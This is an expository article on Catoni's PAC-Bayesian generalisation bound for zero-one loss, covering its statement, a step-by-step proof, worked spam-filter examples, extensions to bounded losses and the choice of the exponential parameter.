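# Catoni's PAC-Bayesian bound for zero-one loss

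## What the bound guarantees and the quantities it uses

Catoni's bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory, the field that studies how well rules learned from data perform on new data. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input, and the bound converts a classifier's error rate on its training data into an upper limit on its expected error rate on new data. Olivier Catoni, a mathematician at the CNRS in Paris, published it in 2007. It is a PAC-Bayesian bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the limit holds with high probability, at a level the user chooses. "Bayesian" refers to two probability distributions over classifiers, a prior and a posterior, that appear in the formula.

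If a spam filter mislabels 10 of the 1,000 messages it was trained on, Catoni's bound lets its user guarantee something about its performance on future mail without keeping any messages out of training. Testing the filter on withheld messages is the simplest approach, but Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) points out that for some learning problems, training on the withheld examples would have made the difference between a useless classifier and a perfect one. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a generalised form of the bound to language models that act as judges in safety oversight.

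### Why the training error misleads

The zero-one loss of a classifier on an example is 1 if the classifier mislabels the example and 0 otherwise. The true risk R(h) of a classifier h is the probability that h mislabels a new example. The empirical risk r(h), or training error, is the fraction of the n training examples that h mislabels. We can compute r(h) from the training examples, but we can't compute R(h) because it depends on the unknown distribution that produces the examples.

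Independent sampling links the two. Each example comes from the same unknown distribution, no example influences another, and the new examples come from that distribution too. The labels may be noisy and the distribution may have any shape. Langford describes independence as the one assumption in this theory that nobody can verify, and it can fail badly in practice. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter, where its accuracy can change drastically. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, makes a slightly weaker assumption than usual. The examples must be independent but may come from different distributions, and R(h) is then the average of the n error probabilities.

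A classifier h that is fixed before the sample is drawn errs on each training example independently with probability R(h), so its training error is an unbiased estimate of its true risk. The estimate is biased downward if the classifier is instead chosen for its low training error. Suppose that 1,000 classifiers all answer by tossing a fair coin, and that the sample has 20 examples. Each classifier has true risk 0.5 and only a 0.6% chance of making four mistakes or fewer, but the best of the thousand does so with probability 99.7%. The chosen classifier will therefore almost certainly have a training error of 20% or less, even though it will be wrong half the time on new examples.

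Seldin gives a more extreme version. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day, and the candidates are all possible assignments of "even" and "odd" to the 2n students. For any sample of n students, some candidate has zero training error. Its predictions for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, are only guesses, so its true risk is at least a quarter.

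The standard fix is to use the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several failures occurring is at most the sum of their separate chances. A single coin-flipper makes at most one mistake in 20 with probability of about 1 in 50,000. The chance that any of the thousand does so is at most 2%, so a winner with one mistake would be decent evidence of something better than coin-flipping. A guarantee for a selected classifier therefore has to account for the number of candidates it was selected from. Simply counting candidates doesn't work for a neural network, because its weights can take infinitely many values.

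### Prior, posterior and divergence

PAC-Bayesian bounds replace the count with a prior P, a probability distribution over classifiers that the user chooses without looking at the examples. Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks because P need not express anyone's beliefs. The limit still holds if P is chosen badly, but it is looser.

Suppose there are finitely many classifiers, and let δ be the largest chance of a false limit that the user will accept. Langford uses the prior P to divide δ among the classifiers, giving each classifier h a share δP(h). The shares add up to δ, so by the union bound the chance that any limit is false is at most δ. Classifiers with more prior weight get tighter limits. The share enters the final formula through its logarithm, as ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ). With a thousand equally weighted classifiers, the first term is ln 1000, or about 6.9, and with a million it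 is only twice that.

The posterior Q is any distribution over classifiers, and it may depend on the data. It need not come from Bayes' rule. R(Q) and r(Q) denote the averages of R(h) and r(h) over classifiers drawn from Q. Catoni gives the practical meaning of R(Q): it is the error rate of a user who draws a fresh classifier from Q for every new input. That is neither the error rate of one classifier drawn once and kept nor that of a majority vote among many. (Catoni has a companion theorem for the single draw.)

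The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the average under Q of ln(dQ/dP), and for finitely many classifiers it is the sum of Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)). With two classifiers and a prior of one half on each:

- If Q also puts one half on each, the divergence is 0.
- If Q puts 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.
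- If Q puts everything on the first, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

If the prior had given the first classifier a probability of only 0.01, the last divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6. It would be infinite if the prior had given that classifier zero probability.

A posterior that puts all its weight on one classifier h has divergence ln(1/P(h)), the same term that appears in the union bound. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, accordingly presents these bounds as a generalisation of the union bound to any set of classifiers, including continuous sets. On a continuous set, the posterior normally has to spread out to keep the divergence finite. Under a Gaussian prior over network weights, for instance, a posterior concentrated on a single setting of the weights has infinite divergence because that setting has prior probability zero, while one spread over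 a small region around the trained weights has finite divergence.

A related quantity compares two coins instead of two distributions over classifiers. The binary kl is

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The binary KL divergence kl(q, p) measures how surprising an observed error rate q is when the true rate is p. Langford derives a classical inequality showing that, for q below p, a fixed classifier with true risk p has training error q or less with probability at most exp(−n kl(q, p)). With n = 1000, p = 0.52 and q = 0.50, this probability is at most 0.45, so the gap of two percentage points is unremarkable. For the same gap with p = 0.03 and q = 0.01, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. Small error rates fluctuate much less than error rates near one half, and a bound that uses this fact can be far tighter for good classifiers.

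### The theorem

Fix a prior P, a failure probability δ and a positive number β, the exponential parameter, before looking at the data. Write c for the complexity term (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, for every posterior Q at once,

**R(Q) ≤ (1 − exp(−βr(Q) − c)) / (1 − e^(−β)).**

Everything on the right-hand side of the bound can be computed from the training data and the user's choices. Researchers call the resulting number a certificate, and call it vacuous when it is no better than the error rate of guessing or the trivial limit of 1.

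Suppose the spam filter was the best of 1,100 candidates with equal prior weight, and its owner accepts δ = 0.05. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln 1100, about 7, and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so c = 10/1000 = 0.01. The training error is also 0.01. With β = 1, the formula gives (1 − e^(−0.02))/(1 − e^(−1)), or about 0.031. The owner can report that the filter's true error rate is at most 3.1%, using a method that fails for at most one sample in twenty.

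About half of that figure comes from the training error. Setting c to zero leaves 0.0157 rather than 0.01, because the formula inflates the training error itself. The other half comes from c, which accounts for the search among candidates and the confidence level. Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only raises the certificate from 0.031 to 0.037. More data shrinks c, and with 10,000 examples and the same training error and divergence, the certificate is 0.017. If β stays at 1, however, no amount of data brings it below 0.0157.

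The role of β is easier to see in a slightly looser version that Catoni also states:

R(Q) ≤ (β/(1 − e^(−β))) × (r(Q) + c/β).

At β = 1 this multiplies both r(Q) and c by 1.58. At β = 0.1 it multiplies the training error by only 1.05 but c by 10.5, and at β = 5 the multipliers are roughly 5 and 1. A small β therefore suits a classifier with many training errors and a small complexity term, and a large β suits the opposite case. Catoni's running example has a single classifier, fixed in advance, with training error 0.2 on 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01. The divergence is then zero, and β = 0.234 gives a limit of 0.2402, compared with 0.293 at β = 1. The user cannot simply try many values of β on the data and keep the best, because the bound would also have to account for that selection.

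With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, Catoni's inequality holds for every posterior Q at once, so Q can depend on the data. When it holds, it covers whichever distribution over classifiers the training procedure returns, no matter how the procedure searched. A weaker theorem would fix Q before the draw and guarantee the inequality only for that Q, with the same probability. The samples on which the inequality fails could then differ from one Q to the next, and someone who looked at the sample first could nearly always choose a Q for which it fails, as happened with the thousand coin-flippers. The probability 1 − δ describes the draw before it happens, and nobody can tell afterward whether a particular sample is one on which Catoni's inequality holds for every Q.

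Langford describes the procedure as an exchange between a learner and a sceptical verifier. The learner commits to a prior before the examples arrive, then studies them for as long as it likes and announces a posterior. The verifier then computes the bound. It needs to know that the prior came first, but not how the learner arrived at the posterior.

### Origins

The idea of a PAC guarantee for a Bayesian-style method goes back to a 1997 paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson. McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998). The stated aim of the 1999 journal version was to let a designer put informed guesses about the problem into the prior while keeping a guarantee that holds under any distribution of examples. McAllester also published *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* in 1999. His bound is the training error plus the square root of (KL(Q‖P)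 + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2)/(2n − 1), in the form quoted by Langford, Seeger and Megiddo in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers* (2001).

The same year Langford and Seeger replaced the square root with the binary kl. Their kl bound, as Langford's tutorial states it, is

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ))/n,

which the user solves numerically for the largest R(Q) that satisfies it. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, supplied a much simpler proof of McAllester's theorem. The kl bound has no β to choose, but it carries an extra logarithm of n that Catoni's bound avoids. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, count these two among the tightest known for losses between 0 and 1.

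Catoni's monograph is subtitled *The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning*, and its vocabulary comes from statistical mechanics. Catoni writes λ for nβ and calls it an inverse temperature. Training error corresponds to energy. The posterior is a Gibbs measure, which in physics describes a system of particles at a given temperature. Here it weights each classifier by its prior probability times exp(−λr(h)), so each additional training error multiplies a classifier's weight by e^(−β). This posterior stays close to the prior at high temperature and concentrates on the classifiers with the fewest training errors at low temperature. For a fixed λ, it also minimizes the bound.

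Earlier drafts of the monograph used a Bernstein bound to approximate the exponential moment of a 0-or-1 error, which is the expectation of exp(−βX) when X is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The final version uses the exact moment, which Catoni remarks is both simpler and tighter. Alquier and others also use the name "Catoni's bound" for a looser theorem, based on Hoeffding's inequality, from an earlier Catoni preprint.

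## Deriving the bound for zero-one loss

The training error is easy to analyse only for a classifier fixed in advance, so Catoni does the probability calculations under the prior, which does not depend on the examples. He then extends the result to the posterior using an inequality that holds for every possible sample.

The six-step proof assumes zero-one loss and independent, identically distributed examples. Here E is the expectation over the draw of the sample. P[f] and Q[f] are the averages of a function f over classifiers drawn from the prior and the posterior, so r(Q) is Q[r].

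### Step 1: the exponential moment of a fixed classifier

Let X be the error of a fixed classifier h on one example. It equals 1 with probability R(h) and 0 otherwise, so exp(−βX) equals e^(−β) with probability R(h) and 1 otherwise. Its expectation is

E exp(−βX) = 1 − R(h)(1 − e^(−β)).

Catoni writes the logarithm of this quantity with the help of a function of p between 0 and 1,

Φ_β(p) = −(1/β) ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))),

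so that E exp(−βX) = exp(−βΦ_β(R(h))). The product nr(h) is the number of training errors, a sum of n independent copies of X. The expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations, which gives E exp(−nβr(h)) = exp(−nβΦ_β(R(h))). The right-hand side is a fixed number, and dividing by it leaves

**E exp(U(h)) = 1, where U(h) = nβ(Φ_β(R(h)) − r(h)).**

This is Catoni's Lemma 1.1.1 for identically distributed examples. It involves no approximation, and it holds whatever the true risk is.

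The function Φ_β sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. For positive β it is increasing and convex, so it lies below the diagonal. For example, at β = 1 it sends 0.05 to 0.032 and 0.5 to 0.38. As β approaches zero, Φ_β(p) approaches p.

*Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) considers comparing r(h) with either the true risk R(h) or Φ_β(R) in the exponent. Using R(h) generally makes the expectation exceed 1 by an amount that depends on the unknown risk, so the final bound needs an extra term. Hoeffding-style bounds cap this term with a quadratic in β. Using Φ_β(R) instead makes the term exactly zero.

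For a spam filter with true risk 0.05, 1,000 messages and β = 1, U is 32.1 minus the number of mistakes. The filter makes about 50 mistakes on a typical sample, so U is usually around −18 and e^U is close to 0. The average of e^U is still 1 because the filter makes far fewer mistakes on a few rare samples. Those samples could also lead the user to underestimate the filter's risk, and the rest of the proof limits how often they occur.

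The calculation relies on the messages being independent. If the 1,000 messages were really 500 messages, each entered twice, the expectation of exp(−nβr(h)) would be (1 − 0.05(1 − e^(−2)))^500, and E exp(U) would be about 22,000 instead of 1.

### Step 2: averaging over the prior

Since the expectation is 1 for every fixed classifier, its average over classifiers drawn from P is also 1. Swapping the two averages gives

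E P[e^U] = P[E e^U] = 1.

Fubini's theorem allows the swap because e^U is never negative and, as Seldin notes, the prior is independent of the sample. If P depended on the data, the swap would no longer be valid. Suppose we put all the prior weight on whichever of the thousand coin-flippers made the fewest mistakes on the 20 examples. At β = 1, U is 7.6 minus the number of mistakes. The selected coin-flipper usually makes three or four, and the expectation of e^U is about 120.

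### Step 3: changing from the prior to the posterior

The next step uses a lemma about probability distributions that has nothing to do with learning. For any bounded function f of the classifier,

**ln P[e^f] = sup over Q of { Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) }.**

To prove it, define a distribution G by reweighting the prior, with dG/dP = e^f / P[e^f]. Taking logarithms gives ln(dQ/dG) = ln(dQ/dP) − f + ln P[e^f] for any Q with finite divergence from P. Averaging both sides under Q gives

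KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − Q[f] + ln P[e^f].

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. So Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) is at most ln P[e^f], with equality when Q = G. If KL(Q‖P) is infinite, the inequality holds trivially. Alquier attributes the lemma to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general.

Suppose two classifiers each have prior weight one half, and f is 2 on the first and 0 on the second. The left-hand side is ln(½e² + ½), or 1.434. For a posterior equal to the prior, the average of f minus the divergence is 1 − 0 = 1. Putting all the posterior weight on the first classifier gives 2 − 0.693 = 1.307. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.8 − 0.368 = 1.432, and the maximum, 1.434, is at 0.881 and 0.119. Concentrating the posterior where f is large raises the average of f but also increases the divergence, and the difference never exceeds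 ln P[e^f].

The function U lies between −nβ and nβ, so the lemma applies to it. For every sample and every posterior,

Q[U] − KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln P[e^U].

The right-hand side does not involve Q. Seldin stresses that the inequality is deterministic: it ties all the posteriors to one random quantity, P[e^U], and a single probabilistic argument about that quantity then covers all of them. In this way it does the work of a union bound on sets too large to count. Exponentiating and taking expectations gives

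E exp( sup over Q of { Q[U] − KL(Q‖P) } ) = 1.

### Step 4: Jensen's inequality

The average Q[U] contains Q[Φ_β(R)], the average of the transformed risks, whereas the user wants a statement about R(Q), the average risk. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Since Φ_β is convex for positive β,

Φ_β(R(Q)) ≤ Q[Φ_β(R)].

Replacing the larger quantity by the smaller one can only lower the expectation. The result is the inequality from which Catoni derives the others, Theorem 1.1.4:

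**E exp( sup over Q of { nβ(Φ_β(R(Q)) − r(Q)) − KL(Q‖P) } ) ≤ 1.**

Catoni points out that the supremum over Q is inside the expectation. The inequality therefore holds even when Q is the worst posterior for each sample, so it covers any rule for choosing Q from the data.

### Step 5: Markov's inequality

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random variable with expectation at most 1 reaches or exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Applied to the exponential in Theorem 1.1.4, it shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

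nβ(Φ_β(R(Q)) − r(Q)) − KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1/δ).

Dividing by nβ and writing c for the complexity term gives Φ_β(R(Q)) ≤ r(Q) + c/β.

### Step 6: inverting Φ

Solving q = Φ_β(p) for p gives the inverse function

Φ_β^(−1)(q) = (1 − e^(−βq)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

It is increasing, so applying it to both sides preserves the inequality. The result is Theorem 1.2.6, which is Catoni's bound:

**R(Q) ≤ Φ_β^(−1)(r(Q) + c/β) = (1 − exp(−βr(Q) − c)) / (1 − e^(−β)).**

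If r(Q) + c/β is larger than 1, the formula returns a number above 1, and the certificate is vacuous.

The zero-one loss makes the inversion possible. Banerjee and Montúfar trace the inequality at the end of step 3 to Tong Zhang, who proved it for any real-valued loss, with the logarithm of the exponential moment in place of Φ_β(R). For a general loss, that moment depends on the whole distribution of the loss, and recovering the true risk from it requires a further assumption or approximation. The distribution of a zero-one loss has only one parameter, its mean, which is the true risk, so the exponential moment determines the true risk exactly.

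The looser linear version of the bound, which multiplies r(Q) + c/β by β/(1 − e^(−β)), follows from 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x with x = βr(Q) + c. In Catoni's notation, the factor is λ/(n(1 − e^(−λ/n))). Alquier's tutorial omits the minus sign in the exponent, which must be a mistake because it would make both the factor and the bound on the risk negative. For β below 2, the correct factor is at most 1/(1 − β/2). Banerjee and Montúfar use this inequality to loosen Catoni's bound further and recover a linear bound of McAllester's.

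### Convex in one direction, concave in the other

Φ_β is a convex function of the true risk. Its inverse, which gives the certificate, is an increasing, concave function of the empirical risk. At β = 1 and c near zero, an extra percentage point of empirical risk adds 1.58 points to the certificate when the empirical risk is close to 0, but only 0.58 points when it is close to 1.

Applying the formula to the average training error is easily confused with averaging the formula's values over classifiers, and the confusion can produce an invalid certificate. Suppose that Q puts half its weight on a classifier with no training errors and half on one with training error 0.4, and that β = 1 and c = 0.01. The theorem applies the formula to the average training error, 0.2, which gives 0.300. Applying the formula to each classifier separately gives 0.016 and 0.532, with a mean of 0.274, but the theorem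 does not support this lower number. Because the formula is concave in the training error, the mean of its values is never higher than its value at the mean training error.

### The steps on a finite set of filters

Suppose the owner of the spam filter has 100 simple candidates and 1,000 complicated ones. The owner expects simple filters to do well and gives each group half of the prior weight. Each simple filter then has P(h) = 0.005 and each complicated one P(h) = 0.0005. There are 1,000 messages, β = 1 and δ = 0.05.

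For a simple filter whose true risk is 0.05, which the owner doesn't know, U is 32.1 minus the number of mistakes, as in step 1. In step 2, the filter contributes 0.005 × e^U to the prior average, and that average, taken over all 1,100 filters, has expectation 1. If a posterior puts all its weight on this filter, then Q[U] = U(h) and KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) = ln 200 ≈ 5.3. Step 3 then reduces to the fact that one term of a sum of positive numbers is no larger than the whole sum. Jensen's inequality holds with equality because there is only one risk to average.

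By step 5, the certificate for this filter is false only if U(h) exceeds ln 200 + ln 20, or about 8.3. This requires the filter to make 23 mistakes or fewer, when it makes 50 on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most δP(h), or 1 in 4,000. The exact binomial probability is about 1 in 90,000.

Suppose now that the best simple filter makes 12 mistakes on the training messages and the best complicated one makes 10. At β = 1 the exponent in the certificate, multiplied by n, is the number of mistakes plus the divergence plus ln(1/δ):

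| Posterior | Mistakes | KL(Q‖P) | ln(1/δ) | Total | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the best simple filter | 12 | 5.30 | 3.00 | 20.29 | 3.18% |
| All weight on the best complicated filter | 10 | 7.60 | 3.00 | 20.60 | 3.23% |
| Equal weight on 50 good simple filters | 13 on average | 1.39 | 3.00 | 17.38 | 2.73% |

The simple filter gets the better certificate despite its two extra mistakes. Its prior weight is ten times as large, which lowers the divergence by ln 10, or about 2.3, while at β = 1 the two mistakes add only 2. The spread posterior does better still, because its 50 filters together hold a quarter of the prior weight. Its divergence is therefore only ln 4, which more than offsets a slightly higher average number of mistakes. Its certificate applies when the owner draws one of the 50 filters at random for each new message.

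For posteriors concentrated on one filter, the ordinary union bound gives the same numbers by applying Markov's inequality to each e^(U(h)) separately. It shows that the probability of any single term P(h)e^(U(h)) reaching 1/δ is at most δ. Catoni's argument gives the same limit of δ for a more likely event, that the sum of all the terms reaches 1/δ, so it also covers posteriors spread over many filters.

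Point-mass posteriors are still in use. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* rounds the candidate models' adjustable parameters so that the set of models is finite, then puts all the posterior weight on the one judge to be deployed. Under its prior, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly ln 2 times the length in bits of the model's compressed description.

### Where the proof gives something away

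Steps 1 and 2 are equalities for zero-one loss and identically distributed examples, and the inversion in step 6 is exact. The change-of-measure lemma in step 3 is an equality only for the posterior that attains the supremum. For any other Q, the slack is exactly the divergence of Q from that posterior. The posterior that attains the supremum weights each classifier by P(h)e^(U(h)), so it favours the classifiers whose training error most understates their true risk. Computing it requires knowing R. It differs from the Gibbs posterior that minimises the certificate, whose weights depend on the training error and not on R.

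Jensen's inequality holds with equality when all the classifiers in the posterior have the same true risk, and the gap grows as their risks spread out. Suppose half of the posterior has true risk 0 and half has true risk 0.2. At β = 1, the average of Φ_β(R) is 0.0676, while Φ_β of the average risk is 0.0653. Someone who knew the first number exactly could conclude only that R(Q) is at most 0.1034. The true value is 0.1, so Jensen's inequality loosens the bound only slightly here, even though the risks are rather widely spread.

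Markov's inequality is exact only for a variable that takes no values except 0 and 1/δ. The exponential of U is far from such a variable, and for the filter with true risk 0.05, the certificate is false only about one-twentieth as often as the proof allows. This slack has a smaller effect on the certificate itself, which depends on δ through its logarithm. A factor of 20 in δ changes the exponent by about 3, the same as three training errors out of 1,000 at β = 1.

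Catoni's bound avoids one source of slack in other bounds in the family. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theorem for any convex function of r(Q) and R(Q). Its proof uses the same ingredients, but ends by replacing an exponential moment that depends on the unknown risk with the largest value of that moment over all possible risks. For Catoni's choice of function, the moment is 1 at every risk, so this step does not loosen the bound. For the kl bound, the maximum can be as large as 2√n or nearly so, and its logarithm is the extra term in that bound.

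### Losses between 0 and 1

Many useful losses take values between 0 and 1. An example is the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, which the paper on language-model judges certifies alongside the zero-one error. Only step 1 needs to change. The function exp(−βx) is convex in x, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

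exp(−βx) ≤ 1 − x(1 − e^(−β)),

with equality only at x = 0 and x = 1. Taking expectations gives E exp(−βX) ≤ 1 − E[X](1 − e^(−β)). The expectation of e^U is now at most 1, where before it was exactly 1, and the remaining steps go through as they stand with R and r as average losses. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, state Catoni's theorem in this form and use it to compare learning with and without features that are available only during training.

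In effect, the bound treats each loss as a coin flip, worth 0 or 1, with the same mean as the loss. Foong and colleagues rely on a more general version of this fact, due to Andreas Maurer, which says that replacing losses in [0,1] with coin flips of the same means never lowers the expectation of a convex function of them. This replacement can make the bound loose when the loss varies little. If a classifier has a loss of exactly 0.5 on every example, its empirical risk is always 0.5. At β = 1 the bound still gives 0.62, even with c = 0, because it treats this classifier like one whose loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

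### Examples from different distributions

Lemma 1.1.1 also covers Catoni's weaker assumption, under which the examples are independent but may have different distributions. If p_i is the probability that h errs on the i-th example, R(h) is the average of the p_i, and independence gives

ln E exp(−nβr(h)) = Σ ln(1 − p_i(1 − e^(−β))) ≤ n ln(1 − R(h)(1 − e^(−β))).

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The expectation of e^U is again at most 1, and the theorem follows with the same constants.

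The guarantee is more conservative when the probability of error varies across examples. Suppose a filter never errs on half of 1,000 messages and errs with probability 0.2 on each of the rest. Then E exp(U) at β = 1 is about 0.10, so for this one filter, Markov's inequality bounds the failure probability at about a tenth of the nominal one.

The true risk, however, is now the expected error rate on a fresh set of examples drawn from the same n distributions. If a filter is trained on 500 messages from a work account and 500 from a private one, the bound applies to mail in that same proportion and only loosely limits the error rate on the work account alone.

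### A lower limit from the same inequality

Theorem 1.1.4 also holds when the exponential parameter is negative. Φ is then concave, but the negative factor in front of it restores the convexity that Jensen's inequality needs. Repeating steps 5 and 6 with −β in place of β gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

R(Q) ≥ (exp(βr(Q) − c) − 1) / (e^β − 1).

The same formula comes from applying the upper bound to the complementary loss, which is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. In Catoni's running example, where the training error is 0.2, the lower limit at β = 0.234 is 0.163, and the upper limit is 0.240. By the union bound, both limits hold at once with probability at least 98%.

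### The bound on the expected risk

Theorem 1.1.4 leads to a second kind of result if Jensen's inequality replaces Markov's. The exponential function is convex, so an exponential whose expectation is at most 1 must have an exponent whose expectation is at most 0. For any fixed rule that turns a sample into a posterior, this gives

E[Φ_β(R(Q))] ≤ E[r(Q)] + E[KL(Q‖P)]/(nβ).

Using the convexity of Φ_β once more and then inverting gives Catoni's Theorem 1.2.1:

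**E[R(Q)] ≤ (1 − exp(−βE[r(Q)] − E[KL(Q‖P)]/n)) / (1 − e^(−β)).**

This formula has no δ because it concerns the average over all possible samples. With 1,000 examples, an average training error of 0.2 and an average divergence of 10, it gives 0.260 at β = 0.354. For a single sample with the same two values, the high-probability bound with δ = 0.01 gives 0.275 at the same β. The second bound is larger because it must hold with probability at least 0.99 for the sample actually drawn.

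The user of one sample does not know the averages on the right. Putting the observed r(Q) and KL(Q‖P) into the formula instead does not give a quantity whose expectation is sure to exceed E[R(Q)], because the formula is concave and Jensen's inequality works against it. The linear version has no curvature, so the substitution is safe there:

(β/(1 − e^(−β))) × (r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/(nβ))

has an expectation at least as large as that of R(Q). Catoni calls this an unbiased empirical bound and warns against leaning on it. Two random quantities can be in the right order on average and in the wrong order on most samples, so choosing between classifiers on this basis is, in Catoni's words, "a hazardous business". Catoni includes it because practitioners often shrink the constants in proven bounds anyway, and it indicates roughly how far they can go without straying too far from the theory.

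The expected version also connects PAC-Bayesian theory with information theory. The best prior is the average of the posterior over all samples. With that prior, E[KL(Q‖P)] equals the mutual information between the sample and the classifier drawn from Q, which measures how much one reveals about the other. This prior is unusable in practice because it depends on the unknown data distribution, but the resulting bound shows that a learning rule that extracts little information from its sample has an expected risk close to its expected training error. Banerjee and Montúfar build their joint treatment of PAC-Bayesian and information-theoretic bounds on this result.

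### Drawing one classifier and keeping it

For a user who draws a single classifier and keeps it, Catoni goes back to the result of step 2, E P[e^U] = 1, and skips the supremum. An average under P is at least the average under Q of the same quantity multiplied by dP/dQ, so

E Q[exp(U − ln(dQ/dP))] ≤ 1.

Markov's inequality now applies to the joint draw of the sample and the classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ over both, the classifier h drawn from Q satisfies

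R(h) ≤ Φ_β^(−1)( r(h) + (ln(dQ/dP)(h) + ln(1/δ))/(nβ) ).

This bound replaces the divergence with the logarithm whose average is the divergence. For the 50 simple spam filters, that logarithm is ln 4 whichever filter is drawn. If an owner draws a filter with 13 training mistakes and keeps it, the bound is still 2.73%, but it now applies to the error rate of that one filter. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it holds for only one rule for choosing Q, fixed before the draw, whereas Theorem 1.2.6 covers every posterior at once.

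## Choosing the exponential parameter without losing the guarantee

Catoni's theorem holds for any positive β that the user fixes before seeing the data. But the β that gives the smallest certificate depends on the training error and the divergence, which the user doesn't know until training is over. There are several ways around this, but each makes the certificate larger.

### How much the choice matters

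Take a posterior with average training error 0.01 on 1,000 examples and a complexity term c of 0.01. The certificate varies with β as follows:

| β | Certificate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 | 0.0378 |
| 1 | 0.0313 |
| 1.16 | 0.0311 |
| 2 | 0.0342 |
| 5 | 0.0586 |

The curve is quite flat near the minimum, so a β that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction still gives about 0.036.

To find the minimum, write r for r(Q) and p for the certificate, so that p(1 − e^(−β)) = 1 − exp(−βr − c). At the best β, a small change in β leaves p unchanged. Differentiating both sides with p held fixed gives pe^(−β) = r exp(−βr − c). The exponential on the right equals 1 − p(1 − e^(−β)), and substituting this gives

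**e^β = p(1 − r) / (r(1 − p)).**

The right-hand side is the odds of an error at rate p divided by the odds at rate r. In the example, the odds are about 1 to 31 at the certificate and 1 to 99 at the training error. Their ratio is 3.18, and its logarithm is 1.16.

Since p itself depends on β, the user has to solve for the two together. Catoni gives an approximation that avoids this:

λ = nβ ≈ √( 2n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (r(1 − r)) ).

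The approximation comes from expanding the exponentials to second order, assuming that βr is small and c is much smaller. In Catoni's running example, with training error 0.2 and δ = 0.01, it gives λ = 240. The exact optimum is 234, and the two certificates agree to four decimal places. In the example with r = c = 0.01, the assumption fails because βr and c are about equal. The approximation then gives β = 1.42 instead of 1.16, but the certificate only rises to 0.0315.

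### Why the best β cannot simply be read off the data

For each β there is a set of samples on which Catoni's inequality fails for at least one posterior. The theorem bounds the probability of that set by δ, but the sets for different values of β need not coincide. A user who fixes β = 1 risks only the failures for that value, but one who computes the certificate at ten values and reports the smallest risks the failures for all ten, and the theorem by itself bounds their combined probability only by 10δ. Alquier gives the same reason for ruling out a λ that depends on the posterior, and Seldin gives the same warning about a Bernstein-type bound.

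The proof fails at its first step if β depends on the sample. For the earlier spam filter with true risk 0.05 and 1,000 messages, the expectation of e^U is exactly 1 for any β fixed in advance. Choosing the β that maximizes U for each sample raises the expectation to about 6.5. With a prior consisting of such filters, Markov's inequality would then bound the failure probability by about 6.5δ instead of δ.

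That doesn't show that the true failure probability is above δ, since Markov's inequality leaves a lot of slack. Foong and colleagues call the certificate from free optimisation with a bare ln(1/δ) the "conjectured PAC-Bayes-kl bound", because nobody had proved it valid.

### When the choice is free

For a single classifier fixed before the draw, the user may optimise β on the data without weakening the guarantee. This is Catoni's Lemma 1.1.2. It justifies using λ = 234 in the running example, even though that value depends on the observed training error.

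Suppose that the classifier's true risk is 0.24, with n = 1000 and δ = 0.01. The certificate is false at β = 0.1 if the classifier makes 184 mistakes or fewer, at β = 0.234 if it makes 199 or fewer, and at β = 1 if it makes 159 or fewer. No β gives a false certificate at 200 mistakes or more, so if any certificate is false, the one at β = 0.234 is false too. This β depends on the true risk, which doesn't change from sample to sample, so its certificate fails with probability at most δ. All the certificates therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the user doesn't need to know this β.

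The argument extends to posteriors that put all their weight on one classifier from a finite or countable set. We apply Lemma 1.1.2 to each classifier h with failure probability δP(h), then add up the failure probabilities with the union bound. If c = 0.01 and the best of 1,100 equally weighted spam filters makes 10 mistakes, the owner who picks it may therefore use β = 1.16 and report a bound of 0.0311. The same holds for a user who deploys a single neural network with weights rounded to a finite set of values.

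The argument doesn't carry over to posteriors that spread their weight over several predictors. For these, the number of mistakes at which a certificate fails depends on R(Q) and KL(Q‖P), and both change with the sample because Q does. So there is no single β, fixed in advance, whose certificate fails whenever any other β's does.

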